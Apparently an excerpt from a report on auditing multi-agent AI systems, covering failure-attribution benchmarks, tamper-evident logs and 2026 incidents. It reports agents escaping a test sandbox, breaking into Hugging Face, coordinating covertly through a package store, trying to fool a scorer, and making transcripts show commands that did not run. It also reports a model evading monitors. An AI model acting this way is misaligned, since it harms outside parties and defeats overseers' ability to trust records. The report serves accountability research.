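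Researchers who study failed runs therefore usually define the cause by asking what would have happened otherwise. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, call a step a *decisive error* if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the rest of the run unfolded from there. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts:

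decisive step = min { i : correcting step i would have made the run succeed }

Choosing the earliest step is a convention, and it may not suit an auditor. Suppose A put the wrong figures in its summary, and B skipped a required check for other clients' data. Correcting either step would have prevented the disclosure, but only A's counts under the definition. The company might reasonably care more about B's step, because the check is meant to catch such mistakes.

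Under this definition, there may also be no decisive step. Suppose A included figures from one other client, and B independently added figures from a second. Correcting either step alone would still leave a disclosure, so neither is decisive, even though both agents made a mistake.

### How well can a model find the responsible step?

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, established the task of naming both the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The 126 "algorithm-generated" runs are fairly short, and the 58 "hand-crafted" ones have up to 130 steps. Experts agreed on the correct answers by reading the logs without rerunning the tasks, so the answer key depends on their judgement about what would have happened otherwise.

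Simple methods did badly at first. In the comparison by Liao and colleagues, a model that read the whole log at once named the right step in 15.9% of the shorter runs, which is worse than the 19.1% expected from choosing at random. Results published in October 2026 are much better. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Agent, shorter runs | Step, shorter runs | Agent, longer runs | Step, longer runs |
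|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Early method, whole log at once | 59.5 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 5.2 |
| EMFA | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| BLADE | 66.7 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct prompt | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct prompt | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, direct prompt | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The last three rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Judging by these rows, a current model with a plain prompt may do about as well as the specialised methods, but the percentages match test sets of only 63 and 28 runs. The best score for steps in longer runs, 39.3%, would be 11 correct answers out of 28, and the true rate could plausibly be between 24% and 58%, so the table can't establish which method is best.

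EMFA, the method of Liao and colleagues, starts from the step where the failure became visible. A language model links each step to the earlier steps that supplied its information, then traces these links backwards, marking where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where someone corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Together the searches produce at most four candidates. The model then judges, without rerunning anything, which of them would have made the run succeed if repaired.

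BLADE examines how agents use information from earlier steps. A model estimates which earlier steps each step relied on and pairs the step with up to two of them. For each pair, it classifies whether the later agent used the information faithfully, misread it, accepted it without checking, passed on an existing error or repaired one. The model then processes the whole run again with these findings and chooses a step, which may be one that had no finding against it. In four sets of runs, information about dependencies alone gave mixed results. Adding the findings raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

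In the Who&When runs, where the failures occurred naturally, only 11.9% of the steps that BLADE marked as introducing a possible error were decisive. An auditor who blamed the agent at each marked step would usually blame the wrong step, because other agents corrected some of the mistakes, and some mistakes had no effect on the result.

Errors that researchers insert on purpose are much easier to find. Guo and colleagues also tested BLADE on Who&When Pro, a benchmark of such errors. BLADE found the inserted step 80.9% of the time on runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents. On the longer runs in the original Who&When, which come from the same team, it found the decisive step only 31.0% of the time. Differences in length may explain part of the gap. Inserted errors may also stand out from the text around them, which would make them poor substitutes for agents' own mistakes.

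The inserted errors left another clue. Magentic-One keeps a separate list of the instructions it gives, and in 636 of 811 runs the inserted error was the only event that didn't match this list. A method could find the error by comparing the events with the list, without understanding the failure. Guo and colleagues removed the list before testing, but a high score on this benchmark means little unless the researchers reporting it did the same.

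Part of the difficulty may be getting a model to report what it has detected. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to find the decisive step from a model's internal activity. With the small model Qwen 7B, the probe was right in 47.6% of the shorter runs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompts. They conclude that the model holds information that its answers don't reflect. But the probe was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so it may also have learned where mistakes tend to occur there. An auditor could use a probe only on a model whose internal activity she can read.

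For an audit, the scores for naming the agent are high enough to suggest where a person should look first, but too low to justify a finding against a supplier, since even the best result on the longer runs was wrong nearly one time in five. EMFA and BLADE also always name a step, and neither can return the verdict "undecidable from the record". The benchmark's answer is always an agent and a step, so it doesn't test whether a method can trace a failure to an unclear request from Priya or to the company's decision to share Tom's password.

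The benchmark runs also failed by not completing a task correctly, but a run can complete its task and still violate a policy. If Priya had asked for a comparison of the two clients, the email might have been exactly what she wanted and still have been a disclosure. None of these tests measured how well the methods find the source of such violations.

### What replay can add

An auditor can test a suspected cause by changing one thing and rerunning the task from that step. If she suspects A's summary, she removes the other client's figures from it, restarts B and checks whether they still appear in the email. This tests the counterfactual directly, without relying on a model to predict the result. Researchers have used replay to produce training examples for AgenTracer, a model that attributes failures to their causes. Another method, FAMAS, compares repeated runs of the same task to estimate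 which agents' actions contribute to failure. Liao and colleagues note that FAMAS takes a lot of computation and requires the correct answer to the task.

One replay is weak evidence, because a language model can act differently each time. Suppose B would disclose the figures in 40% of runs with the original summary and 10% with the corrected one. If the auditor runs the corrected version once and sees no disclosure, she learns little, since 60% of runs with the original would also end without one. If she runs each version once, she has only a 36% chance (0.4 × 0.9) of seeing a disclosure with the original and none with the correction. With 100 runs of each, she would expect about 40 disclosures with the original and 10 with the correction, which would clearly show that the original summary made disclosure more likely. She still couldn't be certain that correcting it would have prevented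 this particular email.

Replay also requires rebuilding the conditions of the original run. The auditor can't send the client test emails, so she needs simulated versions of the tools. She can feed B the recorded results of its original calls, but only until B makes a call that isn't in the log. The client database may also have changed since the original run.

The model that took the action may no longer be available for a replay. If the supplier has retired it, the auditor has to use a successor, and her results will show only what the successor does. If the supplier has updated the model without changing its name, she may not realise that she is testing a different one. Recording the exact model version, the settings and the tool results helps, but the version number is useful for replay only while someone can still run that version. An operator that expects disputes should therefore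 run its replays soon after an incident.

Asking the agent why it acted is quicker but less reliable. Observer warns that the answer is a plausible explanation produced afterwards, which can misrepresent what drove the model. The answer is still worth recording as a lead to test.

### When only the text survives

Sometimes the auditor has no log, only the text the agents produced. For example, a report written by several agents may have been passed along through emails and shared documents without any record of who wrote what. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose marking the text as the agents write it, a method they call *implicit execution tracing*.

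Each agent has a secret key. As it writes, the key makes some words slightly more likely than others, in a pattern too faint for a reader to notice. An auditor with a register of all the keys scores each piece of the text against each key. To reduce the effect of chance, she averages an agent's scores over a window of w consecutive tokens:

score of agent a at position t = (x(t) + x(t+1) + … + x(t+w−1)) / w

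Here x is how well a single token fits agent a's pattern. The author has probably changed at the point where a different agent starts to have the highest score.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Language models given unmarked text identified the right agent less than a third of the time. The marking had no statistically significant effect on the agents' scores on two sets of maths problems.

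Knowing who wrote a passage is different from knowing who caused a failure. The researchers used Who&When runs to test whether a model could identify the agent responsible for a failure. With the original names in place, the model named the responsible agent in 33.1% to 54.2% of the marked runs, depending on which of three prompting methods was used. When the names were removed and then restored from the marks, the figure fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. With neither names nor marks, it was between 0% and 4.2%, but the model then had no names to choose from.

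The researchers describe 21.5% to 24.5% as usable attribution. That is generous, because picking an agent at random would be right 12.0% of the time on the longer Who&When runs and 29.1% on the shorter ones. The marks are much better evidence of who wrote something than of who was at fault. In Priya's case, they might show that B wrote the paragraph with the wrong figures, but not where B got those figures or who had authorised the email.

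The method works only if every agent applies its mark honestly and the auditor, who holds the keys, can be trusted. Heavy rewriting gradually removes the marks, and the researchers did not test what happens when someone deliberately erases or forges them.

Actions are harder to mark than text. *TRACE* (2026) notes that most of a text watermark disappears when an agent's output becomes a tool call, because the log keeps the structured call and not the original wording. It proposes marking the agent's sequence of decisions instead. But an agent makes far fewer decisions than it writes words, and the benchmark tasks in *TRACE* involved anywhere from one or two decisions to about 25. Often only one tool makes sense for the next step, so pushing the agent towards a different one to leave a mark would damage its work. *TRACE* also focuses more on hostile conditions than implicit execution tracing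 does, and argues that attribution is useless if whoever holds the log can quietly remove the mark.

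## Can agents or operators avoid the checks?

Both agents and operators can avoid the checks. An agent can change only what its tools and permissions reach, so an operator can keep the log where the agent cannot alter it. The operator, however, decides what goes into the log, which rules apply, how long the records last and who sees them. Cryptography can expose later changes to the log if an outsider received some evidence before an incident, but it cannot show that the operator recorded everything.

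Agents and operators also have different motives. In the recent cases, agents got around controls that kept them from finishing a task. An operator has more to gain from avoiding the checks after something has gone wrong, when an accurate record could make it lose a customer or a lawsuit.

### What recent evidence shows about agents

An agent that acts outside the recorded path leaves no entry for a program to check. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model built for long tasks got out of its restricted test environment and posted its results publicly, although its user had told it to post them only internally. The benchmark's instructions called for a public post, so the model was apparently trying to finish the task rather than avoid being recorded. A recorder that covered only the test environment would still have missed the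 post.

Agents have also tried to tamper with logs while cheating on a test, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside researchers who investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. These attempts show that agents may target a log they can reach, but not how often they would succeed. Someone else can also instruct an agent to alter stored information. In their scan of the personal assistant OpenClaw, Nian and colleagues found an add-on containing instructions for the agent to change its long-term memory file, which influences how it behaves in later sessions.

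Some violations consist only of permitted steps, and an agent can produce one deliberately. OpenAI describes a run in which each step could look acceptable although the sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. The model's reasoning included an explicit statement that it was working around a control, so an auditor reading it could have recognised the intent. OpenAI then built a monitor that examines whole runs, and replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour.

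Blocking single actions may not help much here. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated a group of organisations whose agents send each other requests. In one scenario, a single request gathered private data from two offices to build a combined profile of someone. As scored by judge models, the attack failed in 31% of trials without any defences and in 32% with all the blocking checks on. A legitimate task involving two offices looks exactly the same, so the researchers allow such requests and flag them in the log for review.

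An agent's stated reasons may be misleading. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, because Astra controlled its written reasoning better and was less likely to include incriminating information. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors, but mostly in tests that instructed it to. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text.

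OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. However, the number of flags also depends on the monitor. If the monitor relied on Astra's reasoning, some of the drop could have occurred because that reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour.

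A rule about actions doesn't have this weakness. In the earlier example, the agent violated R1 by emailing partner B without approval, whatever reason it gave. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) leave the model's reasoning out of their log. They note that it varies between models and versions, raises privacy concerns, and may be something the model's provider forbids customers to log. Without it, an auditor loses evidence of intent, which was quite clear in OpenAI's July case.

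### What operators could do

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their log for disputes in which the operator may have a reason to alter the record. Their argument is based on motive and opportunity, not on a case in which an operator did so, and the same is true of the possibilities in this table. Motive and opportunity are enough reason to design a log that guards against operators, but they don't show how common such conduct is.

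| What the operator does | What an outsider sees | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Switches logging off for some actions | A normal log, perhaps with a gap | Records kept by the services the agent contacted |
| Writes rules too narrow to be violated | Perfect compliance | The text of the rules, and tests on known violations |
| Deletes records early | A routine retention policy | Evidence held elsewhere that the records existed |
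| Discloses selectively | Genuine entries, with others withheld | A complete list of entries, even without their contents |
| Edits records after an incident | A consistent log | A copy or fingerprint that an outsider received earlier |

Most of these methods have innocent explanations, so deliberate avoidance is hard to prove. An operator can delete emails after 30 days to protect customers' privacy, or because it has noticed that complaints usually take 40 days to arrive. A company could replace R1 with "the agent must not email unapproved recipients from the finance mailbox" when the agent has no access to that mailbox. Its program would then correctly report every time that the agent complied. Testing the new rule on the seven-event trace would reveal the problem, because the email to B would pass.

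Selective disclosure is easier to limit if the log separates the list of entries from their contents. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each entry on the list has a sequence number, the time, the name of the tool and a fingerprint of the contents, which are encrypted with a separate key for each entry. An auditor with the full list can see, for example, that the agent used the email tool at 3:10 p.m. and ask for the key to that entry. If the operator refuses, she still knows which entry it withheld. But if the operator chooses which entries to show her, she can confirm only that those entries are genuine.

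Another option is to let outsiders see the material before the operator removes anything. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days to produce its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers can't check the redactions, but they have the word of people who don't work for OpenAI. Those investigators can vouch only for what they had access to. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to lead or review such investigations, with access broad enough to run the models involved.

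### Keeping the log out of reach

The simplest protection against an agent is to have a separate program write the log from an account the agent cannot access. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system for supercomputers in which the core of the operating system records what agents do and a central server keeps the log. This does not stop an operator who administers both machines. *Right to History* (2026) makes the same distinction between agents and operators. Its software protects a user's records from untrusted agents, but would have to run inside specially protected hardware to resist someone who controls the whole computer.

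Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels:

- Level 0: there is no protection, and anyone with access can change an entry without detection.
- Level 1, append-only: the system accepts new entries but does not allow deletion or reordering.
- Level 2, hash-chained: each entry depends mathematically on the one before it, so a change breaks the links that follow.
- Level 3, signed: entries or groups of entries have digital signatures, which an outsider can verify without relying on the original system.

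Only two of the reviewed approaches had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. However, the scale ranks techniques without accounting for who controls them. An append-only log held by an independent archive could protect against tampering by a dishonest operator better than a signed log whose key the operator holds.

### A hash chain with three entries

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry:

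hash of entry i = H(content of entry i, hash of entry i − 1)

Suppose the company logs three events from its email case. The hashes below are invented and shortened, since real ones typically have 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash, stored in the entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager approves an email to A | 0000 | 3f9a |
| 2 | Agent emails B | 3f9a | c17e |
| 3 | Agent closes the case | c17e | 58d2 |

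After B's email causes a complaint, someone changes entry 2 to "Agent emails A". An auditor's program recalculates the hash of entry 2 and gets 90b4, but entry 3 still contains c17e. The mismatch shows that someone changed the log after entry 3 was written.

If the recorder had written "Agent emails A" at the time of the email, every hash would match, because the chain protects whatever the recorder wrote, true or false. If the recorder had never logged the email, entry 3 would follow entry 1, and the hashes would still match. In both cases the agent would pass the check of R1.

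The chain also does little to protect its newest entry, since no later entry contains that entry's hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events, and the chain alone revealed them at every position except the last event. They closed this gap by calculating a summary hash for each batch of events. Nguyen and Husain's log similarly reveals edits and deletions in the middle but not deletions from the end.

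More seriously, an operator who controls the whole chain can rebuild it. After changing entry 2, the company replaces its old hash in entry 3, c17e, with the new one, 90b4. This changes entry 3's own hash to e623, and the new chain is as consistent as the old one. At the speed of Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype, rebuilding a chain of a million entries would take under a minute.

Signatures protect a log only if whoever changes an entry doesn't have the secret key. To sign an entry, a program combines it with the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the result. An agent without the secret key can't forge an entry. But in Nguyen and Husain's design, each organisation signs its log with its own key, so it could alter an entry and sign the new version.

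### Leaving a hash with someone else

If the company had sent the final hash, 58d2, to its client before the complaint, the client could tell that the company had changed the log, because the rebuilt chain ends in e623. The client would not need to see the entries. An auditor, a timestamping service or a public register could hold the hash instead.

A hash held outside also exposes an operator that keeps two versions of the log, one for the regulator and one for the customer. Each version is internally consistent, so nobody can detect the deception by examining only one. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the log revealed none of ten such forks without a hash held outside and all ten with one. These rates follow almost directly from the design, so they show that the software works but not how much tampering it would catch in practice.

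The researchers deposit their hashes on a public blockchain, a shared register that no single party can quietly rewrite. They estimate that making one deposit for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network. Of the methods they compare, only this one doesn't require the parties to a dispute to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They say a timestamping service or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler for companies that already have an agreed auditor, but they did not test those alternatives.

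The operator can still rewrite everything recorded since the last deposit. If an agent records one event per second, depositing after every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of records open to rewriting, and depositing after every 1,000 leaves up to about 17 minutes. If a complaint arrives the next day, as in the report's opening example, even a daily deposit at midnight would happen before the operator knew it had anything to hide. Frequent deposits matter more if the operator, or an intruder in its systems, learns of the incident immediately.

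An operator could also delay its deposits until it knows whether anything has gone wrong, so someone has to watch for late ones. It could run two recorders and later present whichever log looks better, unless it has declared in advance which recorder is official. If the operator destroys the log, the deposited hash still proves that the log existed, but it can't be used to restore the entries. A full copy held by another organisation would solve this, but that organisation would then have customers' personal data, possibly including the confidential record.

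### Aegis and execution proofs

Aegis, which intercepts an agent's tool calls, is at level 3 because it signs its records and links them in a hash chain. Nian and colleagues report that it blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and one call in a hundred was delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds.

The researchers chose the 48 attacks in advance, so these figures don't measure resistance to an agent that adapts when an attempt fails. Even if the 48 were a random sample of all attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. At that rate, an agent that made 50 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one past the program. Such persistence is realistic, since OpenAI found that its long-running model often kept trying where earlier models had given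 up. The figures also cover only blocking and speed, so they don't test whether anyone could tamper with the log.

An execution proof goes further than a signed log by tying the record to the permissions under which the agent acted. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, combine three things: a contract stating what the agent may do and when, the trace, and the information needed to replay the run, such as model versions and the responses of outside services. A program then checks that:

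- the contract was valid when the run began;
- a gateway allowed each action that had an effect, and the action was within the permitted scope;
- nothing with an effect followed from a refused action;
- the hashes, signatures and order of the entries are correct;
- the replay information matches what the entries refer to.

If every check passes, the system issues a certificate. The researchers prove that an attacker can obtain a certificate for a run that broke the guarantees only by forging a signature, finding two pieces of data with the same hash, or exploiting a failure in how the operator set up the system. The first two are practically impossible with current methods, so in practice the proof relies on the operator's set-up. Rhodes and Kang assume that the recorder is honest and the trace is complete, and they state that cryptography does not guarantee completeness. If an agent makes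 a change after a refusal and nobody records it, the checks still pass.

They do propose a way to make the trace more complete. Only one component holds the passwords and keys needed to change anything, and it acts only on requests the gateway has approved and the recorder has logged. An agent that bypasses the gateway then has no credentials unless it finds some elsewhere. Their prototype rejected the bypasses and altered traces they tried, and it added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal run. Both researchers work for the company behind the prototype, and they call their results preliminary.

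An operator with bad intentions can write a contract that permits almost everything, and every run would then earn a certificate. This is easier than defeating the proof.

Protected hardware could provide some evidence that the operator did not bypass the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a sealed environment that reports a fingerprint of its own code, which an outsider could compare with a published version. They have not built this. Nguyen and Husain's software already sends signed reports of an agent's model, tools and instructions to the organisation that receives its requests. But the computer running the agent produces those reports, so someone who controls that computer can falsify them.

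### Comparing the log with other parties' records

The services an agent contacts keep their own records, which the operator can't edit. If the company deletes the email to B from its log, the outside mail provider still has an entry, and B may too. An auditor can match the company's log against the provider's by time, recipient and message number, and look for entries that appear in only one. To keep the text private, the parties can compare hashes of the messages, as long as they calculate them from exactly the same data.

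A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anyone cheated. If an email appears in the provider's log but not the company's, the company may have concealed it, or a member of staff may have sent it from the same account. If it appears only in the company's log, the entry may be false or the email may have failed to send. The auditor should expect some mismatches from retries and unsynchronized clocks, and concentrate on those that would change a verdict.

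The comparison works only for actions that reach someone else, so it can't check when the agent reads the company's own database. Approvals are a bigger problem, because R1 depends on them and they exist only in the company's records. After the complaint, the company could leave the email to B in place and insert an approval for B just before it. The mail provider's log would still match the altered record. A hash deposited before the complaint would reveal the insertion, so the two defences are much stronger together. Neither would help if the company had logged a false approval when the email was sent.

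One company's log can also reveal changes to another's. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, when one company's agent passes a task to another's, the receiving agent's log stores the hash of the entry that requested the task. If the first company later changes the request and rebuilds its chain, the hash in the second company's log will no longer match. Neither company has to pay for a register, but the protection fails if they agree to change both logs or if the second company deletes its own.

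Nobody has shown how well comparing different organisations' logs works for agents in practice. Nguyen and Husain intend each organisation to keep its own log of the requests it handles, but in their simulation all eight organisations wrote to a shared log, so there were no separate logs to compare.

### Should the rules be secret?

An agent that knows a rule's exact limit can stay just inside it. A method from Nagarajan and colleagues could prevent this. It summarises each run in a ledger before anyone writes a policy, so the company can write the rule after the run, when the agent can no longer plan around its wording. The researchers designed the method to save work, not to prevent evasion, and did not test whether agents behave differently when they don't know the rules.

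Keeping the basic policies secret would make little sense. The company wants the agent to get approval before emailing anyone, so it has to tell the agent to do so. It would also be unfair to blame a supplier for breaking a rule it had no chance to follow. And secrecy would let a dishonest operator choose the rule after seeing the log.

A better compromise is to publish what the agent must do and keep the details of detection private, such as which runs a reviewer will read and what score triggers an investigation. These details may not stay secret for long. OpenAI warns that a model working over long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system. A check after the fact reveals less to the agent than blocking an action does, because the agent gets no immediate response to learn from. That advantage disappears if the developer trains the agent on the verdicts, since training can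 teach a model to satisfy the check without following the policy.

An operator can keep a detection rule private and still prove later that it didn't invent the rule after a complaint. Before the period the rule covers, the operator adds a long random number to the dated text, so that nobody can find the rule by guessing, and deposits a hash of the result with an outside party. In a dispute, the operator reveals the text and the number, and the outside party checks that they produce the same hash. The outside party also needs to know how many rules the operator has deposited, because the operator could otherwise deposit twenty versions and reveal only the one that its agent had followed.

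## What did the records show in the incidents of 2026?

In the incidents of 2026 that became public, investigators could usually reconstruct much of what the agents had done. Linking those actions to the company that ran the agents took longer, nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face and four months after an attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, but staff let the test continue.

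| Incident | When the agents acted | Who linked it to the agents' operator | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | OpenAI, on July 20 | 9 days |
| RubyGems | Mainly May 11–12 | Outside researchers, who published on September 11 | 4 months |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI, during August | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's test runs | From April | Anthropic, which disclosed them in July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
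| UK AI Security Institute's test runs | July 25–28 | The institute ran the agents itself | No search needed |

### Two companies with half a record each

OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software weaknesses. They broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 26.

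Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, cut off access on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that it later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The earliest was from July 9, two days before the agents entered production, according to the blogger Dubach. Hugging Face could tell from this record that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

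OpenAI had the rest of the evidence but didn't know it. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17 only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems that had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. While cleaning up, OpenAI's responders searched files that agents had stored in an account at another company and found Hugging Face credentials among them. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The matching credentials, server name and account connected the two cases on July 20.

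Nobody had designed the two records to fit together, and only a few strings of text that happened to appear in both linked them. Making the link also took some luck, because the July 19 alert came from later misbehaviour against OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on July 13, there would have been no such alert, and the link might have depended on Hugging Face working out whose server it had found.

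### The earlier alerts

OpenAI's report also lists what its staff had seen before July. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The message board was in Artifactory, the store from which agents fetched software packages.

On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Late on July 4, Artifactory failed under the agents' activity, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and brought up a rebuilt version. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the public internet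 within a day.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the message board existed or what it meant, although their responders had identified it on June 27. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing and failing to act on several warnings. The June 27 alert was accurate and the people who investigated it understood much of what was going on, so more logging would not have changed their decision.

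OpenAI says the monitoring it uses now, in which a model reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim when it already knew what to look for, and the June 27 alert had come much earlier and stopped nothing. The new instructions to staff may matter more. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Whether they keep doing so will depend on how many false alerts they get, a figure OpenAI's report does not give.

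### What the agents' own records added

The three outside researchers who investigated the attack for METR worked mainly from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and reasoning from one agent's run. The copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, the researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files.

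METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

The messages also recorded a kind of delegation chain that most audit designs do not expect. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it. No person had authorised any of this, and the original instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target. An auditor who followed the chain back from the attack would reach another agent, then a test whose instructions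 prohibited what the agents were doing.

Investigators with different records gave different accounts of the motive. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and seemed to be mapping what it could do. OpenAI's report describes agents searching online for solutions to the test. METR, which had read the agents' reasoning and messages, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many were already convinced their task was impossible, so they were looking for a way to make a false success look real. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts.

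These accounts can partly be reconciled, since the hundreds of agents may have had different goals. Which account is right doesn't affect whether the agents broke a rule against entering other companies' systems, but it does affect the remedy, because hiding the answers better does little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved in its own evaluations. This is strong evidence that impossible tasks led agents to use the board. OpenAI also reviewed the research model's training and found that agents had earned rewards for cheating and for probing systems outside their task, and that both behaviours had become more common. The agents' break-in could therefore be traced back to the tasks and rewards that OpenAI's staff had set up, and to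 their advice on June 27 to carry on.

### What stayed uncertain

The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, which would miss agents that had used the board but not taken part in the attack. METR pointed out such gaps, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board. To test the coverage, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Most of the transcripts had missing pieces, so the investigators could see a little over 90% of the activity.

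The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Those times matter a great deal for checking a rule that involves two agents, such as one requiring agent A's approval before agent B acts, but not for a rule about a single agent, whose steps are already in order. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing budget to restore the missing times, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

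At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, showed clear evidence that an agent had made the record show one command while a different one ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because the altered outputs were in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied as unredacted, but the two organizations may be referring to different logs. A program checking METR's copies against the rules would have evaluated a few commands that never ran.

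The investigators could not read everything themselves, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, for most of the analysis. This used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided and produced well over a thousand pages. METR found mistakes in the model's work, including a large amount of data it had missed for a chart. When an agent had submitted a malicious change to private Hugging Face code under an innocent description, GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied but was not confident it would have noticed.

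OpenAI and METR had limited the inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the earlier events in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR also never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of July 12, when the attack covered by the inquiry was well under way.

### Would a rule have flagged it?

Two ordinary rules would have been enough, if the logs had supported them.

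The first rule is that only a named member of staff may create an administrator account in the package store. Agents broke this rule on the evening of June 26, according to OpenAI's timeline. A nightly check would have reported the violation by June 27, eight days before responders discovered an unauthorised account and two weeks before the break-in. By July 20, responders had 22 such accounts to remove. Checking this rule requires only a record of each new account's creator and privileges.

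The second rule is that a test agent may contact only addresses on its approved list. After the rebuild, agents first broke it at 00:06 UTC on July 8. Hugging Face's systems first leaked internal data at 04:38 on July 11, so a program that checked the logs daily would have had three days to raise the alarm. But the agents reached the internet through the package store, which they were allowed to use, so a log of each agent's own connections would have shown only permitted contact with the store. The program would have needed to check the store's outgoing requests. Because many test runs shared one credential for the store, this check could have shown that some agent had broken the rule, but not which one.

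OpenAI says that, even before the incident, its controls were meant to address unauthorised outbound traffic and poor visibility into what a model did on the network. The policy existed, but there was no check at the point where the agents got around it. A rule against agents messaging each other would have been much harder to automate, because the agents wrote their messages as folder names, and a program looking for messages would not have checked there.

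### RubyGems: caught in a day, attributed in four months

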